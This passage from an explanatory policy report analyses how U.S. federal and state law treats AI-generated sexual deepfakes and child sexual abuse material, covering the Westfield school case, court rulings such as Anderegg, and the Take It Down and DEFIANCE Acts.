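The privacy argument is weaker for a fake, because a fake reveals nothing true about the victim's body. At the second hearing, the law professor Ari Waldman compared sexual deepfakes to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. But both depend on someone believing a falsehood, so a maker could try to avoid the comparison by labelling the image as fake. The argument from psychological harm still applies to a labelled image, for the reason Gregory gave. Waldman proposed banning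 the intentional distribution of sexually explicit, photorealistic images of identifiable people without their consent, a ban that would not cover Connolly's cartoon.

### Children, real and generated

Minors had much stronger protection. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, lists three kinds of child pornography, the term that federal law uses for CSAM:

- images whose production involved a real minor in sexually explicit conduct
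- computer images that are "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor in such conduct
- images that someone created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it

The Westfield pictures fit the last description best. A minor is identifiable if people can recognise her from her face or another distinguishing feature, and prosecutors do not have to prove her name. The main difficulty is the phrase "sexually explicit conduct", which includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area but not nudity alone. Some fake nudes of students could therefore fall outside the definition.

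Connolly suggested using the laws on minors to help the Westfield girls, which was a better idea than it seemed from the discussion. Overton agreed, but warned that those laws did not always clearly cover deepfakes. At the second hearing, Carl Szabo of NetChoice went further, saying that existing law required "an actual photo" of abuse, so people who altered innocent pictures escaped it. He was wrong about federal law, which had covered altered images of identifiable minors since 1996. In March 2024, the FBI publicly warned that realistic AI images of identifiable minors in sexually explicit conduct were illegal.

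Sexual images of wholly generated children are a harder case. In 1996 Congress banned images that "appear to be" of a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, the Supreme Court struck down this ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in April 2002, insofar as it covered pictures made without real minors. The Court reasoned that making such pictures abuses no child, and that the possibility that they might encourage abuse was not enough reason to ban them. The rule on altered images of identifiable children survived because the challengers had not contested it.

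Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of April 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture showed an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings and cartoons. This narrower wording may still conflict with *Ashcroft* when no real child is involved.

The act also relied on obscenity law, which was safer because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, shows sex in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Section 1466A, in the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* (2023), bans producing, distributing, receiving or possessing obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1466A* notes that the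 ban applies even if no real minor ever existed.

Doermann's answer to Burchett was therefore only partly right. Burchett thought that courts would not allow a child pornography conviction over a generated face. Doermann, who said he was not a legal scholar, replied that previous laws had "required a victim" but lawmakers were closing the loophole. This roughly describes the law after *Ashcroft*, but 20 years before the hearing Congress had passed a law that required no real victim. The definitions also partly answer Burchett's question about how investigators can establish age. A generated person has no age, so the "indistinguishable" test depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude.

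### The attorneys general's letter and later cases

Mace also quoted a letter from the attorneys general of 54 states and territories, who urged Congress to address the use of AI to exploit children. She said it was from the previous month, but Gregory cited coverage of it from September. The attorneys general warned that AI could combine photographs of abused and non-abused children into realistic images of children "who do not exist but may resemble actual children". Any of the rules above might apply to such an image, depending on whether a viewer could recognise someone in it and whether making it involved images of real abuse.

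The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 36 million reports in 2023, of which 4,700 were of AI-generated content. It had not received any reports of such content before that year. These figures do not show how many images or children were involved. Over 70 percent of the AI reports came from companies other than the AI platforms. John Shehan of the center told the second hearing that it was still unclear how federal and state laws applied to some of this material, including nude images of children.

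The most important ruling since then concerns Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI images of children and with sending some to a minor. According to The Independent, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, and prosecutors said many of them showed child sexual abuse. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed.

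On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, agreed with the judge. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* together protected Anderegg's possession of obscene virtual images in his home. The decision was unanimous. It covers only images that do not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reported that one judge agreed that precedent required this result but wanted new guidance from the Supreme Court.

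The ruling leaves prosecutors with considerable power. The headline of the Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules* is misleadingly broad, but the article says that the production, distribution and transfer charges were still pending. Someone who downloads such images may also be guilty of receiving them. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional (Counsel Stack, *United States v. Eddie Seaton*). In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

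States have passed more explicit laws. Pennsylvania made it a crime to create or share AI-generated CSAM, according to WHYY's report on another school investigation, *AI photos showing girl students with nude bodies roil private school*. New Jersey's governor signed a bill against harmful deepfakes in April 2025, after a campaign by Francesca Mani and her family, according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation. Congress had not changed the three-part federal definition of child pornography as of the edition of the code certified in September 2025.

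The table applies the federal law of November 2023 to a realistic sexual fake of three different people.

| Person shown | Criminal law | Right to sue | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield student | Child pornography, if the image showed sexually explicit conduct | Yes, if the image met that definition; otherwise only the untested argument under section 6851 | Whether a nude image was "lascivious", and whether police could prove who made it |
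| Adult celebrity | No specific crime; laws on obscenity, threats or extortion might apply | Arguable under section 6851, but untested | Whether section 6851 covered fakes |
| Child who does not exist | Section 1466A, if the image was obscene; perhaps also the "indistinguishable" rule | No real victim to sue | Whether the government could punish private possession at home |

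## The bills before and after the hearing

Joe Morelle first introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act in 2022 to fill some of these gaps. He reintroduced it as H.R. 3106 on 5 May 2023, six months before the hearing. According to ProPublica's *H.R.3106*, it gained 58 cosponsors, 54 of them Democrats. Morelle introduced it again in March 2025 as H.R. 1941. A bill-tracking page, wtfvote.us' *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act*, rates the 2023 and 2025 versions a 100 percent match, so the newer text is a good guide to what Connolly and Overton supported at the hearing.

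The *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would let people sue anyone who disclosed a realistic sexual fake of them while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that they had not consented. A successful plaintiff could recover either their actual losses or $150,000, plus the defendant's profits, punitive damages and legal costs. Consent would count only if the person depicted had signed a written agreement describing the fake.

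The bill would also make it a crime to disclose such a fake, or threaten to, either with intent to harass or harm the person or with reckless disregard for the harm it would cause. The maximum sentence would be two years, or ten if the fake was likely to facilitate violence or affect government business, including elections and foreign relations. A disclaimer saying that the image was fake would not be a defence.

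Overton had called the bill "a good start", and it meets his conditions on penalties and intent. He had also wanted it to cover people who create fakes, but it covers only those who disclose one or threaten to. Connolly later said that the bill would also prohibit creating fakes, but the text does not support this.

The House Judiciary Committee received H.R. 3106 on the day Morelle introduced it and took no action on it. In May 2024, Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a companion bill, which also stayed in committee. H.R. 1941 had also not left committee by early 2026.

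### Mace's bills and the second hearing

Mace introduced her own bill, H.R. 7567, the *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), on 6 March 2024. It would have set a prison sentence of up to five years for knowingly or recklessly producing or distributing a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person depicted. Prosecutors would not have had to prove any harm or intent to harm. The bill followed Overton's advice on creators more closely than Morelle's did, but someone could have gone to prison for making a fake and never showing it to anyone. Punishing creation alone would probably have been harder to defend under the First Amendment than banning distribution.

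H.R. 7567 did not give victims a right to sue. Mace cosponsored a bill that did, the House version of the DEFIANCE Act (H.R. 7569), which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the same day. Neither bill got out of the Judiciary Committee.

Six days later, Mace held the second hearing, "Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes". According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Dorota Mani complained mostly about Westfield High School. She said the school had refused her daughter's request for a counsellor during questioning, and that administrators who had never seen the pictures had declared them deleted. A harassment report from November still had no conclusive outcome, though she said one was due within ten days. The school's rules mentioned Walkmans and pagers but not AI. Mani wanted new laws, better school policies and a meeting with the companies that host such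 images or process payments for them. None of the bills would have dealt with her complaints about the school.

John Shehan of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children said that offenders were turning children's ordinary social media photographs into nudes, and that some used sexual fakes to extort money from the children. He said police usually learned of AI-generated material after it had spread, because most AI companies other than OpenAI made little effort to detect or report it. Stability AI, which owns the image generator Stable Diffusion, had not registered to report to the center's tip line. Shehan asked Congress to consider making AI platforms liable if they facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material.

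The other two witnesses disagreed about how much new law Congress needed to pass. Carl Szabo represented NetChoice, whose stated mission is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and for free expression" (Szabo, *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, 2024). He argued that existing laws against fraud and harassment already apply to AI. As an example, he said a detection company had traced the fake Biden robocall to ElevenLabs software, which allowed police to identify and arrest the person responsible. He also warned that some state bills defined AI so broadly that they would cover a calculator or a refrigerator.

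The law professor Ari Waldman replied that enforcing current law would not be enough. Most victims cannot afford a lawsuit, and many perpetrators have no money to pay damages, so he wanted criminal penalties as a deterrent. Szabo agreed that the law had gaps on both CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. NetChoice had drafted model state bills on each, which he said Wisconsin was about to enact.

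Mace told the hearing that she would soon introduce a bill on voyeurism, and on 21 March 2024 she introduced the Stop VOYEURS Act, H.R. 7778. According to LegiList's *Stop VOYEURS Act of 2024*, it never got past referral to the Judiciary Committee. That spring she also introduced the SUE Voyeurs Act, the VANISH Act on revenge porn and sextortion, and a bill to strengthen the existing right to sue. None of her 2024 bills became law. She reintroduced the bill on the existing right to sue in March 2025. According to her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Reintroduces Bill to Crack Down on Nonconsensual Pornography* (2025), it would raise the maximum civil penalty from $150,000 to $500,000. Her RESPECT Act of July 2025 proposed tougher penalties than those in the Take It Down Act, which by then was law.

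### What the Take It Down Act does

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version, S. 146, in February 2025, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April. President Trump signed it on 19 May.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) uses the term "digital forgery" for an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered with AI or other technology. The image qualifies only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic one. Connolly's cartoon of a naked politician in a crown would not qualify. A labelled deepfake might qualify, but the law does not mention labels, so a defendant could argue that a prominent label makes the image distinguishable.

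For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm

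The rule for minors is in one respect harder to satisfy. Consent and public concern do not matter, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, and actual harm is not enough. A student who says he shared a picture as a joke therefore has a defence that might not work if the victim were an adult, though a jury might well conclude that he meant the joke to humiliate her.

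The maximum sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for an image of a minor. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. Courts must also order restitution. The law does not punish making a fake. Existing laws still cover images that qualify as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child abuse.

The act does not define "publish", which could matter a great deal in schools. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a court might decide that sending an image to one person in a direct message is not publishing. One federal court has interpreted publishing more broadly, but in a case about a different section of the Communications Act. A Snapchat group is somewhere between a private message and a public post.

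### Removal within 48 hours

The law gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. It mainly applies to public websites and apps that carry user-generated content, and it excludes email and broadband providers. The person shown, or their authorised representative, must send a signed request that includes the image's location and a statement of good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

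A drafting problem could weaken the rule. The criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal provisions mention only the first. The Congressional Research Service noted that a court could infer that platforms do not have to remove fakes. The opposite reading seems better, since the act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction and its full name includes the word "Deepfakes". If courts agree, that would also help people who sue over deepfakes under section 6851, which also uses the term "intimate visual depiction".

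The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal rule since 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A platform might argue that section 230 still protects it from such claims, because the new law does not address the conflict.

The criminal provisions took effect a year earlier, when Trump signed the law. According to Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, the first person convicted, in April 2026, was someone in Ohio who had used AI to make and distribute nonconsensual images. Federal authorities seized websites in June 2026.

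### The dispute over wrongful removal

Critics object mainly to the removal rule, arguing that platforms will receive requests to take down lawful material and that the person who posted it has no way to challenge the decision. The Congressional Research Service cites statements by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which advocates for victims and had campaigned for years for a federal criminal law.

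The incentives support the critics, because a platform that leaves an image up risks a penalty, while one that removes it in good faith is immune from claims even if the image turns out to be lawful. The person requesting removal must sign the request but need not swear to it under penalty of perjury. With 48 hours to decide, a small website may simply delete whatever people report.

There are some safeguards, since the immunity covers only good-faith removals where the facts make unlawful publication apparent, and the commission can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply". Supporters, including Meta and Google, could also point to the harm caused by delay. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift received more than 47 million views within hours, before X, formerly Twitter, removed them, according to Connolly. Even a 48-hour deadline would have been too slow to prevent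 that. These points justify quick removal, but they don't justify denying the person who posted an image the right to appeal afterwards.

The criminal provisions are easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than the removal rule, because they share several limits with the state laws that have survived such challenges, such as the exception for matters of public concern. Those state laws had no comparable removal rule, so the decisions upholding them are of little help in judging whether this one is constitutional.

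### The right to sue under the DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act did not give victims a new right to sue. Two days after Trump signed it, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and eight cosponsors from both parties introduced S. 1837, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would amend section 6851 to cover deepfakes explicitly, settling the question Timmons and Mace had disagreed about in November 2023.

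A person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly:

- made it or possessed it, intending to disclose it
- disclosed it
- asked for it and received it

The defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored, that the person did not consent. A victim could also sue someone who made a fake without planning to share it, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. Receiving an unsolicited fake would not by itself make someone liable. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the bill specifies that labeling a fake as fake does not affect liability.

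Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual damages, including the defendant's profits. Courts could add punitive damages, order the defendant to delete the images and let the victim use a pseudonym. Victims would have ten years to sue after discovering the violation or turning 18, whichever was later.

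Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, opposed an earlier version, arguing that it could expose platforms to frivolous lawsuits over material they hosted unknowingly. The Senate passed that version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The 2025 text partly addresses Lummis's objection by requiring that a defendant act "knowingly", though a platform might still have to go to court to show that it had not.

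The same thing may be happening again. The Senate passed S. 1837 on 13 January 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that no senator objected. The bill then went to the House. Williams (2026) reported in *Capitol Lens* that Ocasio-Cortez and the media personality Paris Hilton held a news conference there on 17 November to demand a vote. Semblen's position tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, shows the bill still at the House desk after the news conference, and there was no sign of a vote in early December. The bill will expire if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

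### A student and a celebrity

If the Westfield events happened now, the Take It Down Act would help most with pictures that showed nudity but not sexually explicit conduct, which federal child pornography law might not cover. Prosecutors would still have to prove who shared the pictures, which the Westfield police could not establish, as well as what he intended and that posting to a Snapchat group counts as publishing. A girl or her parent could demand that a platform covered by the law remove the pictures, but could not use the law to have copies removed from classmates' phones.

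Under the DEFIANCE Act, she could sue the boy who made the picture, anyone who passed it on and anyone who had asked him for it. She would have until at least her 28th birthday to sue, and by then she might know more about who was involved. A civil case also requires less proof than a criminal one. But she would need a lawyer, and a teenage defendant might be unable to pay $150,000 in damages.

An adult celebrity would find the removal rule the most useful, because she could use it without knowing who posted the image. But she would have to send a separate request to each platform, and an altered copy might require a new one. A prosecution would need an identifiable publisher, who might argue that a sexual fake of a politician was a matter of public concern, or that an actress had already exposed her body in a film. The first argument seems weak for ordinary pornography, but the act does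 not rule it out. Morelle's bill would have specified that a person's fame alone does not make such an image a matter of public concern.

The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue even someone who made the fake for private use, if she could find him. Unlike most victims, she could probably afford a lawsuit, but Waldman's point about defendants with no money would also apply to her.

### Looking for the hearing's influence

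Morelle's bill and the campaign behind it both predated the hearing. In a statement for the March 2024 hearing, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI, 2024) wrote that it began working on nonconsensual intimate images in 2013. Over the next decade, it helped raise the number of states with laws against sharing such images from 3 to 48. It also helped draft an earlier federal criminal bill, the SHIELD Act, and Morelle thanked the group for helping with his bill.

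Mace's H.R. 7567 is the bill most plausibly connected to the hearing. She chaired the hearing in November, and four months later she proposed a criminal offense that matched much of Overton's advice. But her own explanations suggest other causes. Her office's *Mace Introduces Bill Aimed to Combat the Growing Threat of Deepfake Pornography* (2024) presented the bill as a response to the spread of fakes of people such as celebrities and public figures, and did not mention the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfake Porn Without Consent is Target of House GOP Bill* (2024) linked lawmakers' concern to cases like Swift's.

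Mace also said in March that recent experiences had taught her a lot about the law's weaknesses in "the last hundred days or so," a period that began in early December, after the hearing. She described discovering that someone appeared to have secretly recorded more than a dozen women in her district. She had already noticed the gap in section 6851 before the November witnesses answered her question about it. The hearing may have strengthened her interest, but there is no direct evidence that it produced the bill.

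The evidence linking the hearing to the Take It Down Act is weaker. My Privacy Blog traces the law to a 2023 case in Aledo, Texas, Cruz's home state, where a student made fake nudes from classmates' innocent photographs and posted them on Snapchat. The Senate also held its own hearing on AI-generated sexual images, where the opening speaker said that victims who are not celebrities usually struggle to get the images removed. The law's provisions do not mention Mace's hearing, and the only known connection between the two is that the law came later.

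None of the findings in the DEFIANCE Act cites a hearing. The finding that labels do not reduce the harm resembles Gregory's testimony, but Morelle's bill had already rejected disclaimers as a defence, so the idea need not have come from Gregory. The Senate took the 2025 bill directly from its Judiciary Committee by unanimous consent, without waiting for a committee report that might have explained the bill's origins.

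Joe Morelle used the second hearing to promote his bill. *Morelle pushes to make nonconsensual, AI-generated deepfakes a federal crime* (2024), from his office, quotes him as saying the hearing had "underscored what I have long believed". By then he had met Dorota and Francesca Mani several times, including at an event in Washington with Tom Kean, the Republican whose New Jersey district includes Westfield. Kean joined Morelle in introducing the 2025 version of the bill.
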